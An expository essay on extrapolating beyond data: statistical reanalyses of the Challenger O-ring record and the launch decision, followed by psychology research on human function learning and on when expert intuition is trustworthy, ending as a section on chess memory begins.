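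The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Each booster had three "field joints" between segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint, a primary and a secondary behind it, kept the burning gas inside. Gas could erode a ring, or blow past it before it had sealed. After each flight, engineers inspected the rings from the recovered boosters. The record covered 138 primary rings, six per flight, of which nine showed damage. On 28 January, gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster at or shortly after ignition. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died.

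### The flights without damage

Staff at Thiokol and two NASA centres argued by telephone for about three hours that evening. Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F. NASA asked the company to reconsider. Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and then approved the launch, although some of their engineers vehemently opposed it. In a fax to NASA, the company called the temperature data "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blowby", but also warned that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat.

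The best-known statistical study of the decision is *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. In its introduction, which Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints, they write that a plot of the flights with O-ring distress, and only those flights, played an important role in the discussion. Accounts differ on this. Stanford University's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, a teaching note by Jeffrey Simonoff, has a table of the same seven flights, but according to Simonoff two Thiokol employees produced it afterwards to illustrate the reasoning, and the charts they faxed that night were less informative still. The seven flights were these:

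| Temperature (°F) | 53 | 57 | 58 | 63 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged rings out of six | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two worst flights are the coldest and the warmest of the seven, and a straight line through the points is almost exactly flat. The other sixteen flights had no damage, and all of them took place at 66°F or above. When *Case study*, a worked example in statistics, adds them to the plot, the line slopes clearly downwards. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above it. If temperature made no difference, and the seven flights with damage fell at random among the 23, the four coldest would all be among them about once in 250 times. (This overstates the evidence a little, because one picks the dividing line at 65°F after seeing the data.)

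The undamaged flights were evidence about the effect of temperature, but the people who prepared the plot left them out because they felt those flights carried no information about it. The strength of that evidence can be calculated by comparing the likelihoods of two hypotheses. On the first, every ring has a 6.5% chance of damage (9 in 138) at any temperature. On the second, the chance falls along a curve from 26% at 53°F to 1.4% at 81°F. A flight at 78°F has a 67% chance of coming back undamaged on the first hypothesis and 89% on the second, so an undamaged flight multiplies the odds for the curve by about 1.3. Together, the sixteen undamaged flights multiply those odds by about 10, while the seven flights with damage multiply them by only about 2.

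Cherry wonders how people would have read the plot if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two. The line through the seven points would then have fallen by about 0.03 damaged rings per degree, over half the slope for all 23 flights, and someone might have reached the right conclusion even from a plot that left out the flights without damage. The two rings on that flight also differed from the others because gas had blown past them without eroding them.

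Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, blamed the engineers for the launch. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that a single plot of damage against temperature for every flight would have prevented the launch. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* defends the engineers. They could not have drawn Tufte's plot, it argues, because they had tried to obtain the temperatures of the earlier flights and did not have them. They argued from the physical evidence instead. After the 53°F flight they had found blackened grease behind the primary rings, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. After the 75°F flight the grease was light grey, over an arc of 30 to 40 degrees. The table gives both flights a 2, but the engineers concluded that the cold one had come much closer to disaster. This seems a fair defence of the engineers, though not of the decision. The Rogers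 Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the decision-makers did not know that the engineers had advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that the engineers still opposed the launch after their managers changed position.

### The logistic model

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley treated the record as 138 separate trials, one for each primary ring, and fitted a logistic regression. If p is the probability of damage to a ring at temperature t, the model is

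log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × t

or, solved for p,

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b × t))

Each extra degree multiplies the odds of damage by e^b, whatever the temperature. With nine damaged rings, the best-fitting values are a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156, so the odds of damage fall by about 11% for each extra degree (95% interval 2% to 19%). The data are about 22 times as probable under this curve as under the best constant rate. If temperature had no effect, a ratio that large would occur about 1.3% of the time.

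Everyone who has published such a fit knew how the launch ended, and a factor picked out after an accident often looks more important than it is. This is less of a concern here than usual, because Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had suspected the cold since the flight of January 1985, a year before the accident. He also had a physical reason to suspect it, since cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly.

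Damage to a primary ring was usually survivable, because the secondary ring could still hold. Dalal and his colleagues therefore estimated the probability that a field joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, and estimated that postponing the launch until it was 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. Their model treats the six joints as independent, so 13% for the whole shuttle corresponds to about 2.3% for each joint.

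They also gave a range for the first step, the probability that the gas would erode a given primary ring at 31°F. They simulated new data sets from the fitted curve, refitted the curve to each one, and looked at how much the prediction varied. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, reports the result as a distribution with a median of 0.95 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. He points out that this is about as much information as observing three rings at 31°F would have given. No rings had been observed at that temperature, and Draper thought the interval was too narrow. The simulations show how much the prediction could vary by chance with data from only 23 flights, assuming the logistic curve is correct at 31°F.

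### Agreement at 65°F and disagreement at 31°F

Even with the logistic form fixed, the extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the data. Two versions of the record circulate in textbooks, and University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits the same model to both. One has nine damaged rings, as above. The other has eleven, with more of them on the coldest flight. The Toronto page prefers the version with nine and suggests that the two count slightly different things. From its coefficients, the damage probabilities are as follows:

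| Damaged rings | a | b | a + 65b | p at 65°F | a + 31b | p at 31°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.085 | −0.1156 | −2.43 | 8.1% | 1.50 | 81.8% |
| 11 | 11.663 | −0.2162 | −2.39 | 8.4% | 4.96 | 99.3% |

The two fits cross near 65°F, where their estimates of the probability that a ring is damaged differ by about a third of a percentage point. At 53°F they give 26% and 55%, and at 31°F they give 82% and 99.3%, so a ring's chance of escaping damage at 31°F is about 26 times smaller under the second fit. A third fit, by Simonoff, omits the 75°F flight, whose rings had suffered only blow-by, and gives 96% at 31°F.

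Uncertainty about the slope grows in the same way. Going from 53°F to 31°F multiplies the odds of damage by e^(0.1156 × 22), or about 13, but this factor ranges from 1.7 to 97 across the 95% interval for b. More flights between 53°F and 81°F would narrow that range, so this part of the uncertainty is sample-reducible in Young's sense.

More flights in that range would not show whether the logistic form holds at 31°F. The statistician Michael Lavine made this objection in 1991. Other S-shaped curves fit the 23 flights about equally well but give different predictions in the cold, where no flight had tested any of them. *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991) continued the exchange in the same journal. The 1989 article already contains material for a reply to Lavine, because it includes a sensitivity analysis with alternative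 models, done before the logistic one was chosen. Its conclusion that the risk at 31°F was unacceptable does not require the figure of 0.95 to be exact. But its interval does depend on the logistic form, and there Lavine's objection seems right.

### A bound that needs no curve

Lavine also asked what follows if one gives up the curve and keeps only two assumptions, that rings fail independently and that the risk of damage does not fall as the temperature drops. Write p(t) for the probability of damage at temperature t. The second assumption gives

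p(53) ≤ p(31) ≤ 1

On the 53°F flight, two of the six rings were damaged, so the natural estimate of p(53) is 1/3. Draper reports Lavine's result that every value of p(31) from 1/3 to 1 then fits the record equally well. Under the assumption that risk does not fall as temperature drops, warmer flights can support a minimum risk at 31°F, but no number of undamaged warmer flights can rule out damage to every ring at that temperature.

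The 1/3 is an estimate from six rings, so it is not a firm minimum. A more careful bound uses the four coldest flights together, on which five of 24 rings were damaged. If the risk does not fall in the cold, each of those rings had at most a p(31) chance of damage. If p(31) were 8.6% or less, five or more damaged rings out of 24 would occur at most 5% of the time. Assuming that cold does not reduce the risk, the flight record therefore supports a minimum of about 9% for p(31) with 95% confidence, and a best estimate somewhere between 33% and 100%.

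The assumption about direction comes from knowledge of rubber, not from the 23 flights. Norton recommends relying on facts of this kind, and engineers can check this one in a laboratory.

Some statisticians prefer a general method that widens its own bounds outside the data. Gaussian processes, a Bayesian way of fitting curves, often do this. *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) proposes another method, which measures how far a new input lies from the training data, learns how the error grows with distance, and widens the predicted range accordingly. The first test used 40 noisy points from the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4, to make predictions for x between −8 and 8. The curve rises to 64 in the training interval and 512 in the wider one. A standard Bayesian neural network gave good ranges inside the training interval,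 but outside it the ranges failed to contain the data. The new method's ranges contained the curve, and on eight benchmark data sets they contained essentially all the held-out observations.

Some of those ranges are too wide to be useful. On a power plant data set, the average range outside the training region was about 75 times as wide as the spread of the middle 90% of the answers. The method also uses existing data to learn how error grows, so it assumes that errors further out will follow the same pattern. A metal that yields at two kilograms, or rubber that stops sealing at an untested temperature, would break that assumption.

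### Averaging over six models

Draper responded to Lavine's problem by keeping several curves and averaging them. He took six models from the 1989 sensitivity analysis and gave each a prior probability of 1/6. Three use temperature alone: the logistic, the probit and the complementary log-log. Each turns a straight line into an S-shaped curve, but they approach 0 and 1 at different speeds. A fourth model adds the pressure at which technicians had tested the joints for leaks, a fifth adds the square of the temperature, and the last has no temperature effect. Draper counted only erosion as damage, which leaves seven damaged rings.

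| Model | Average probability of damage at 31°F | Posterior probability of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 97% | 28.2% |
| Logistic | 90% | 28.6% |
| Probit | 85% | 30.0% |
| Logistic with leak-test pressure | 88% | 6.4% |
| Logistic with temperature squared | 54% | 6.3% |
| No temperature effect | 5% | 0.5% |

The record lowers the probability of the last model from about 17% to 0.5%, but does little to distinguish the first three. The odds between probit and complementary log-log started at 1 to 1 and ended at 1.06 to 1, yet at 31°F one gives a ring about a 15% chance of escaping damage and the other about 3%. These two curves fit the record almost equally well, while green and grue fit their data exactly equally.

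The weighted average is 88%, the same as the mean that Dalal and his colleagues got from the logistic curve alone, but the 90% interval widens from 0.5–1 to 0.33–1, and the variance rises from 0.028 to 0.047. Draper splits this variance, as Haußmann and colleagues do, into the average variance within the models (0.034) and the variance between them (0.013). The new distribution contains about as much information as observing one ring at 31°F, instead of three.

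More than half of the between-model variance comes from the model with a temperature-squared term, which has only 6.3% of the weight. This model's curve can show risk falling again at low temperatures, and its distribution for 31°F is concentrated near 0 and near 1. Dropping the model, on the grounds that cold does not make rubber safer, raises the average to 90%. Giving it ten times the prior weight of each other model results in an average of 75%. Draper reports that doubling the prior of any one model leaves his conclusions much the same. That is somewhat reassuring, but the posterior weights measure only how well each model fits between 53°F and 81°F, so the average at 31°F depends mostly on which models the analyst included.

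Draper argues that as an analyst added models, the spread of their predictions for 31°F would eventually stop growing. Any model consistent with the engineers' judgement that cold increases the risk of O-ring damage must predict a risk above what the cold flights imply. Lavine's bound supports this argument.

Draper's other example, the price of oil, applies averaging to a problem with higher stakes and less evidence to constrain the result. In 1980 a working group at Stanford ran ten economic models under each of twelve scenarios. Its central scenario implied a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper averaged over all the scenarios and models and added an allowance for ordinary forecasting error, which widened the 90% range to between $20 and $92. Scenarios and models each accounted for about 40% of the variance. A price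 of $13 was still less than 1% likely, but it was no longer out of the question, and Draper argues that governments and companies with that forecast would have hedged more. The averaging could include only the possibilities the working group had thought of, however. Draper concedes that no one knows how much probability to set aside for "other", which is the problem of the catch-all hypothesis, and he says that it has no solution.

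### Engineers' judgement as an input

If the weights on the curves depend on judgement anyway, analysts could ask for that judgement openly. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) do this in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*. A group of experts first assesses the probability of damage to a ring. The model then combines that prior with the evidence from temperature, and the experts use judgement to extend the inputs beyond the temperatures covered by the flights. The model produces a set of probabilities for 31°F, one for each assumed strength of the temperature effect, and decision makers choose a value or a lower bound from the set.

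Bayes' rule in odds form shows how the probability of damage depends on the likelihood ratio the experts choose. Suppose they agree on a 5% chance of damage before considering temperature, or odds of 1 to 19. If they judge 31°F to be 5 times as typical of damaged rings as of undamaged ones, the probability of damage rises to 21%. At 20 times as typical, it rises to 51%, and at 100 times, to 84%.

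Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz present the method as a replacement for logistic regression, which they consider inherently deficient for forecasting outside the sampled range and for combining data with expert judgement. Their method is more open, because in a logistic fit the judgement about the cold is part of the choice of formula, where a manager reading the result is unlikely to notice it. But it doesn't supply the missing observation. People on the telephone disagreed about how strong the effect would be at 31°F, and a group of experts can all be wrong about that.

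Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, also starts by admitting that uncertainty about the model beyond the range of the data "cannot be data driven". He offers curves to suit a pessimistic or an optimistic decision maker and demonstrates them on the Challenger record. The statisticians Peter McCullagh and José Bernardo objected that the proposal lacks a loss function that is independent of the model. This objection seems serious, because a manager who fears a disaster can already express that fear by assigning the disaster a large loss, and choosing a curve that also makes it more probable would count the fear twice.

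### Whether to wait

The choice that evening was between launching at 31°F and waiting for a warmer day. Let D be the cost of the delay and L the loss if the shuttle and its crew are destroyed, and let q31 and q60 be the probabilities of catastrophic failure at the two temperatures. Launching at once has an expected cost of q31 × L. Waiting costs D + q60 × L. Waiting is therefore better when

q31 > q60 + D/L

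Suppose the delay costs $10 million and the loss $5 billion, so D/L is 0.002. Both figures are only illustrations, and people will object to any price for seven lives. Using the 1989 estimate of a 2% risk at 60°F, waiting is better if the risk at 31°F is above 2.2%. If that risk is 13%, the expected cost is $650 million for launching and $110 million for waiting.

The dispute over the curve concerns damage to a primary ring, so its effect on this choice depends on how often damage leads to disaster. A 95% risk of damage to a ring and a 2.3% risk of disaster at a joint imply that about one damaged ring in 40 leads to disaster. If that proportion is the same at every temperature, the shuttle's risk passes 2.2% when the probability of damage to a ring passes about 15%. The two fits on the Toronto page give 82% and 99%, and Draper's average is 88%. Lavine's range begins at 33%, which corresponds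 to a risk of about 5% for the shuttle and an expected cost of about $250 million. Waiting is the better choice at all of these probabilities. The proportion could well be higher in the cold, since the secondary rings were made of the same rubber, and that would strengthen the case for waiting.

If temperature had no effect, or almost none, launching would have been the better choice, because a delay would have cost $10 million and gained little or nothing. Draper gave this possibility a probability of 0.5%, but the people on the telephone did not have his analysis, and some of them believed that temperature made no difference. If the effect was real and waiting would have cut the risk from 13% to 2%, the delay would have saved an expected $550 million. Waiting was then worth its $10 million cost if the probability of a real effect was above 1.8%. With the smaller effect at the bottom of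 Lavine's range, a reduction from 5% to 2%, the threshold was about 7%. A manager who was 90% sure that temperature did not matter should have waited in either case, because the remaining 10% chance of an effect was above both thresholds.

Thiokol's phrase "not conclusive" could be accurate without supporting the launch. According to the Online Ethics Center, the burden of proof had shifted during the evening, so Thiokol had to show that Challenger was not ready to fly. Inconclusive data could not show this, and neither could any other data from above 53°F. NASA was also unused to reasoning from probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

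The launch decision hardly needs one of the rules for choosing when people cannot agree on any probabilities. Xuming He (2008), in *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook*, calls the right decision uncontroversial and the example the least interesting part of Fygenson's paper. Draper likewise found that averaging reinforced the 1989 conclusion, because the wider distribution put even more of its probability above any risk NASA could have accepted.

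The choice of curve would have mattered if waiting had been much more expensive. With the same $5 billion loss, a $300 million delay would have been worth it if it cut the risk from 13% to 2%, but not if it cut the risk from 5% to 2%. NASA would then have had to decide between the upper and lower ends of Lavine's range, and the data from the 23 flights could not have settled the question. It could have paid for ground tests of the joint at 31°F. On the same figures, a launch at 60°F still carried an expected loss of $100 million, so a better joint would have been worth paying for even in a warm winter. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

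## How people extend curves, and expert judgement beyond its field

The statisticians who extended the O-ring record to 31°F wrote down a formula, so anyone could see what they had assumed about the cold. Most people extend curves without writing anything down. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driver learning how far to press the pedal in a rental car for a given acceleration. After ten minutes in town, she knows this for gentle starts and has some expectation of what the pedal will do on a motorway, where she has not yet tried it.

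Psychologists have studied such expectations since the 1960s with a task called function learning. A participant sees one number, guesses a second number that depends on it, and then sees the right answer. After many rounds, the experimenter asks about first numbers outside the range the participant has practised on.

### Training from 30 to 70, testing from 0 to 100

Few studies had tested extrapolation when DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained 108 students at Purdue University. On each training trial, a bar on the screen showed the dose of an unknown substance on a scale from 0 to 100. The student predicted how much arousal the dose would cause by filling in a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, and a third bar then showed the correct level. All 200 training doses lay between 30 and 70. One group learned a rising straight line, y = 2.2x + 30, another learned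 a rising curve that gradually levelled off, and a third learned a hump, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12. The students then made predictions without feedback for 45 doses, of which 15 were new doses inside the training range, 15 were below it and 15 were above it.

By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale. For new doses inside the training range it was 3.2, so interpolation was almost as good as recall. Outside the range, nearly everyone's answers moved in the right direction but had larger errors. People underestimated the straight line and overestimated both curves. The hump falls almost to zero at both ends of the scale, but the students who extended it on both sides gave average answers of 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. A straight line that continued the hump's slope from a dose of 70 would reach 77 at a dose of 100, so on average these students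 seem to have extended the hump in an almost straight line from where their data stopped.

DeLosh and his colleagues also varied how many different doses the students saw in training. Some saw 8 doses many times each, others saw 20, and others saw 50 a few times each. The number of doses made no reliable difference to their answers outside the training range. This agrees with Young's point about sampling from the wrong region, since a student who has seen 50 doses between 30 and 70 still has no observation at 90.

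The averages conceal differences between people. Of the 36 students who learned the hump, 29 extended it downwards on both sides and five did so only at the low end. The other two answered every dose outside the range with a level they had learned inside it. DeLosh and colleagues point out that training and interpolation alone could not have revealed these differences. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes a similar split with a V-shaped function, which people learned for inputs between 80 and 120. When tested further out, some continued the two arms of the V, and others turned it into a zigzag. Both continuations fit all the training data. According to *Function estimation*, how a person extends a curve seems to be a stable trait, which also predicts how that person sorts objects into categories.

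The students might have been relying on beliefs about drugs and arousal. To check this, DeLosh and his colleagues tested the hump-shaped function again with 24 students and a story about a plant hormone and plant height. They told these students to memorise the pairs and did not mention any relationship between them, but the answers outside the training range were nearly the same as before. However, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a Purdue dissertation, reports that people fell back on their existing beliefs about the subject when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training function very well.

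### Answers passed from person to person

In 2007, two of Lucas's co-authors and a colleague had used another method to bring out what people expect. They trained a student on 50 pairs of numbers, then tested him or her on 50 inputs, half of them new. The student's answers became the training data for the next student, and so on through a chain of nine, none of whom knew where the numbers came from. The experiment used 32 chains, with 288 students in all. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random pairs.

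In 28 of the 32 chains, the answers became a rising straight line. Three chains ended in a falling line, and one had not settled after nine students. A U-shape or a cloud of random points usually turned into a line within a few steps. All eight chains that began with a falling line kept it for at least one step, which suggests that people find falling lines less natural than rising ones but more natural than most other shapes.

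Bayes' rule predicts a drift of this kind. Suppose every learner in a chain chooses between "rising" and "falling", with priors of 80% and 20%. Each learner passes on a single hint, which matches the learner's own choice 90% of the time. The next learner works out the posterior and picks a hypothesis at random with those probabilities. If the previous learner chose "falling", two things can happen:

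- With probability 0.9 the hint is "falling". The posterior for "rising" is then 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 31%.
- With probability 0.1 the hint is "rising", and the posterior for "rising" is 97%.

Together these give a 37% chance that the next learner chooses "rising". By the same method, a learner who follows one that chose "rising" has only a 9% chance of choosing "falling". If the chain starts with "falling", the chance of "rising" is 37% after one step, 57% after two, 68% after three and almost 80% after nine, when what the first learner saw makes almost no difference. The chance never goes above 80%, which is the prior.

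This result depends on how the learners choose a hypothesis. If each one took the more probable hypothesis, it would always follow the hint, because 90% accuracy outweighs a prior of 80%. The chain would then spend half its time on "rising", whatever the prior. The human chains are therefore good evidence that people favour rising lines, but we can't conclude from 28 chains out of 32 that the average student's prior for a rising line is 88%.

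### One data point and two kernels

Lucas and colleagues used Gaussian processes to turn these preferences into forecasts. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves. The learner chooses a kernel, k(x, x′), rather than listing the curves one by one. The kernel gives the covariance between a curve's heights at the inputs x and x′. If nearby inputs have a high covariance, the learner expects a smooth curve. With other kernels, the learner expects straight lines or waves.

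Suppose the learner has observed heights y at some inputs and wants to predict the height at a new input x\*. If its average curve before any data is flat at zero, its forecast is a normal distribution with

mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

as Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, write them. K is a table of the kernel's values for every pair of observed inputs, k\* is the list of its values for the new input paired with each observed one, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed heights. The variance formula doesn't contain y at all. With a fixed kernel, the learner's uncertainty at x\* depends on where it has looked and not on what it found there, so even a series of very surprising observations would leave it unchanged.

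With a single observation y₁ at x₁ and no noise, the formulas reduce to

mean = y₁ × k(x\*, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁)

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*, x₁)²/k(x₁, x₁)

A learner observes a height of 2 at x = 1 and predicts the height at x = 4. A squared-exponential kernel with length 1 and variance 1 is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Its value for inputs 4 and 1 is e^(−4.5), or 0.011, so the predicted mean is 2 × 0.011, about 0.02, and the variance is 0.9999. A linear kernel, x × x′, allows only straight lines through zero. Its value for the same inputs is 4, so the predicted mean is 2 × 4 = 8 and the variance is 16 − 4² = 0. The table adds a third kernel, which allows the line to cross the axis anywhere.

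| Kernel | Curves allowed | Mean at x = 1.1 | Mean at x = 4 | Variance at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−(x − x′)²/2) | Smooth curves | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |
| x × x′ | Straight lines through zero | 2.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 + x × x′ | All straight lines | 2.1 | 5 | 4.5 |

The three forecasts nearly agree near the observation. At x = 4 they differ by as much as 8 units, and because they all use the same observation, the difference comes entirely from the prior. Before the observation, the first two kernels both gave the height at x = 1 a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They therefore gave the observed value of 2 the same likelihood, so the odds between them did not change.

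The variances matter as much as the means. At x = 4, a learner with the squared-exponential kernel has in effect returned to its prior, with a variance of almost 1. A learner with the linear kernel is certain, because only one straight line runs through both the origin and the observed point, and it will still be certain if the true curve bends and its prediction is wrong. Gaussian processes often widen their bounds outside the data, as noted in the last section, but only if the kernel allows the curve to behave differently there.

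Lucas and colleagues gave their learner four kinds of curve: rising lines, falling lines, quadratics, and other smooth curves. They set the prior weights in the ratio 8:1:0.1:0.01, which makes a rising line 88% probable before the learner sees any data. They based these weights on how hard people find each kind of curve to learn, and did not adjust them to fit the extrapolations. The prior odds of a rising line against the "other smooth curves" category are 800 to 1. If a learner put those odds on the first two kernels in the table and saw a single point, it would forecast 7.99 at x = 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

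For the straight line and the levelling curve in DeLosh's experiment, the model's forecasts outside the training range had correlations of 0.97 or more with the students' average answers. For the hump the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because the prior favoured lines too heavily. An extended version of the model, in which different points can belong to different relationships, raised it to about 0.96. DeLosh's own model, which learns the pairs by association and continues them in straight lines, had the same score but needed two parameters fitted separately for each function. Correlation is a lenient test, since forecasts half as large as people's answers everywhere would still score 1.

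The model describes the bias towards rising lines without explaining where it comes from. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) argue that people have adapted to the relationships they meet in everyday life. They had a large language model invent about 10,000 prediction problems, such as predicting weight from calories eaten, and supply the numbers. About 75% of the relationships were linear, and most of these rose from near zero. They then trained a neural network on the problems and compared its predictions with the curves people had drawn when asked to guess the relationship behind a scatter plot. Beyond the range of the dots, the network's mean squared error against people's curves was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a network trained on Lucas's hand-set prior.

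The better fit supports the idea that the bias is learned, but it may have a less interesting explanation. A language model learns from what people have written, so the problems it invents could reflect people's expectations as well as the world's regularities. Jagadish and colleagues compared their problems with real data sets, which reduces this concern, although people also choose which data to collect. Even if the bias matches everyday problems well, it can still fail on an atypical curve, as it did when DeLosh's students applied it to a hump-shaped one and were off by 60 units or more.

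### Waves, trends and their combinations

People don't extend every curve as a straight line. Someone who sees several years of airline passenger numbers will probably expect both the upward trend and the yearly wave to continue. Schulz and colleagues proposed that people build complicated curves from a few simple parts. Their model has three basic kernels, for lines, waves and smooth curves, and can add or multiply up to three of them, so it can represent the airline pattern as a line plus a wave.

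In the first experiment by Schulz and colleagues, 52 people saw curves that ran from 0 to 7 and chose among three ways of continuing them to 10. They chose the continuation built from simple parts 69% of the time, the one from a more flexible kernel 17%, and the one from a plain smooth kernel 14%. The flexible kernel can fit almost any repeating pattern without dividing it into parts. The curves had come from combinations of simple parts, so the participants were mostly right. But when the researchers generated new curves from the flexible kernel, another 65 people still preferred the combination of simple parts, by 68% to 32%, even though it no longer matched the source of the curves.

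In another experiment, 36 people drew the missing parts of curves by hand. Inside the range of the data, the plain smooth kernel and the combined kernel were about equally close to the drawings, with average distances of 56 and 58. Outside it, the combined kernel was clearly closer, with an average distance of 84 compared with 98 for the smooth kernel. So two theories of what people expect, like two curves, can be nearly impossible to tell apart within the range of the data.

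*The Human Kernel* (2015) infers the kernel from people's forecasts instead of choosing one in advance. It assumes that a person's answer is a random draw from their posterior. On that assumption, the spread of someone's answers to the same question measures how uncertain they are.

### How sure people are outside the range

Jegminat, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian regression explains how human participants handle parameter uncertainty*, measured this spread. Seven participants looked at four dots from a hidden parabola and placed a fifth dot further to the right, where they thought the parabola would pass. Each parabola was equally likely to open upwards or downwards, and its height at the fifth dot's horizontal position was typically about +4 or −4. The four dots lay close to the bottom or top of the parabola, where the two kinds look much alike, and the experimenters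 shifted the dots up or down by random amounts. They repeated every set of four dots 20 times.

When the shifts were small, the participants' answers to the same set stayed close together. With larger shifts, some answers were at the upper position and some at the lower one. A participant who wanted to keep the average squared error low would have put the fifth dot near zero when in doubt, but no parabola in the experiment passed through there. The average forecast for the spring, 70 centimetres, had the same problem. A Bayesian model that kept the whole posterior predicted the answers better than models that kept only the best parabola.

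At the highest noise level, though, people's answers varied less than the Bayesian model predicted, and they settled on one direction too often. Jegminat and colleagues suggest that people judged the noise afresh from each set of four dots. If the dots happened to lie neatly along a parabola, people took them to be accurate, even though random shifts sometimes produce that pattern. On this account, a good fit to four points near the middle made people surer about a point well outside them.

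Participants in that experiment did not have to rate their confidence, and such ratings are rare in research on function learning. Schulz and colleagues collected similar ratings by asking 50 people how well they could predict further points on a curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings rose with the number of points shown and were higher for curves built from simple parts. But the question concerned a randomly chosen input, so the ratings don't separate confidence inside the range of the points shown from confidence outside it.

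There is more evidence on confidence from quizzes than from curves. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* examines groups selected for their confidence on one set of questions and then asked to vote on another. Even when confidence went with accuracy on the first set, the selected group sometimes did drastically worse on the second. One reason is that a person can be both confident and right about a few questions by luck. Institutions face the same problem when they choose an expert for past successes and then ask about something new.

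### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Two psychologists with opposite reputations tried to settle when expert intuition is reliable. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses and admired their intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported, to their own surprise, that they largely agreed. An intuitive judgement deserves trust under two conditions:

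1. The environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes.
2. The person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what the cues mean.

An environment can be regular even when chance plays a large part. In poker, for example, the odds are stable, and a good player can learn them. Kahneman and Klein thought that firefighting and much of medicine met the first condition, but that picking individual shares and forecasting politics decades ahead did not. Feedback can be missing even where the environment is regular. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never find out how the patient is doing five years later, so she can become skilled at predicting immediate reactions and remain poor at predicting long-term outcomes.

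Klein's best-known case, from *Sources of Power* (1998), is a lieutenant whose crew was hosing a kitchen fire in a house. The fire didn't respond as it should have, and the living room was too quiet and hotter than a small kitchen fire could explain. The lieutenant ordered everybody out without knowing why, and shortly afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was in the basement. His experience gave him a strong sense that this fire did not match the ones he knew. He could act well without knowing which hypothesis was right, because leaving the house was safe under all of them.

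Kahneman's contrasting case came from his service in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He and his colleagues watched groups of recruits try to get a log over a wall and predicted which of them would do well in officer training. Reports from the officers' school later showed that the predictions were hardly better than guesses. The assessors knew this but still felt sure of their judgement about the next group, which Kahneman called the illusion of validity.

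Kahneman and Klein concluded from such cases that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that the judgement is valid. People feel confident when their information forms a consistent story, even if the information is poor. This warning seems right when we know nothing about an expert except how sure she sounds, but it doesn't mean that confidence never carries information. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler showed that American weather forecasters' predictions of rain were well calibrated. The forecasters' confidence is informative because they make such predictions daily and learn the answer within a day.

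Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for identifying patients about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicions and was usually right, but he did not wash his hands between patients. Each new case was about as probable under the hypothesis that he was spreading the disease as under the hypothesis that he was recognising it early. More patients would only have made him surer of his gift, but washing his hands for a week would have shown him which hypothesis was true.

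Both conditions describe the expert's training, so they justify trust only if the new case comes from the same environment. Kahneman and Klein discuss this problem as fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. The two questions sound alike and concern the same company, and the analyst may answer both with the same ease. Similarly, the engineers at Thiokol knew a great deal about O-rings, but none had seen a shuttle launch at 31°F.

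### Chess positions, real and shuffled

Chess provides a cleaner test of what happens to expertise when its material changes. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters could look at a position from an unfamiliar game for a few seconds and then put nearly all the pieces back in place, while weaker players could place far fewer. A natural explanation was that masters have better memories.

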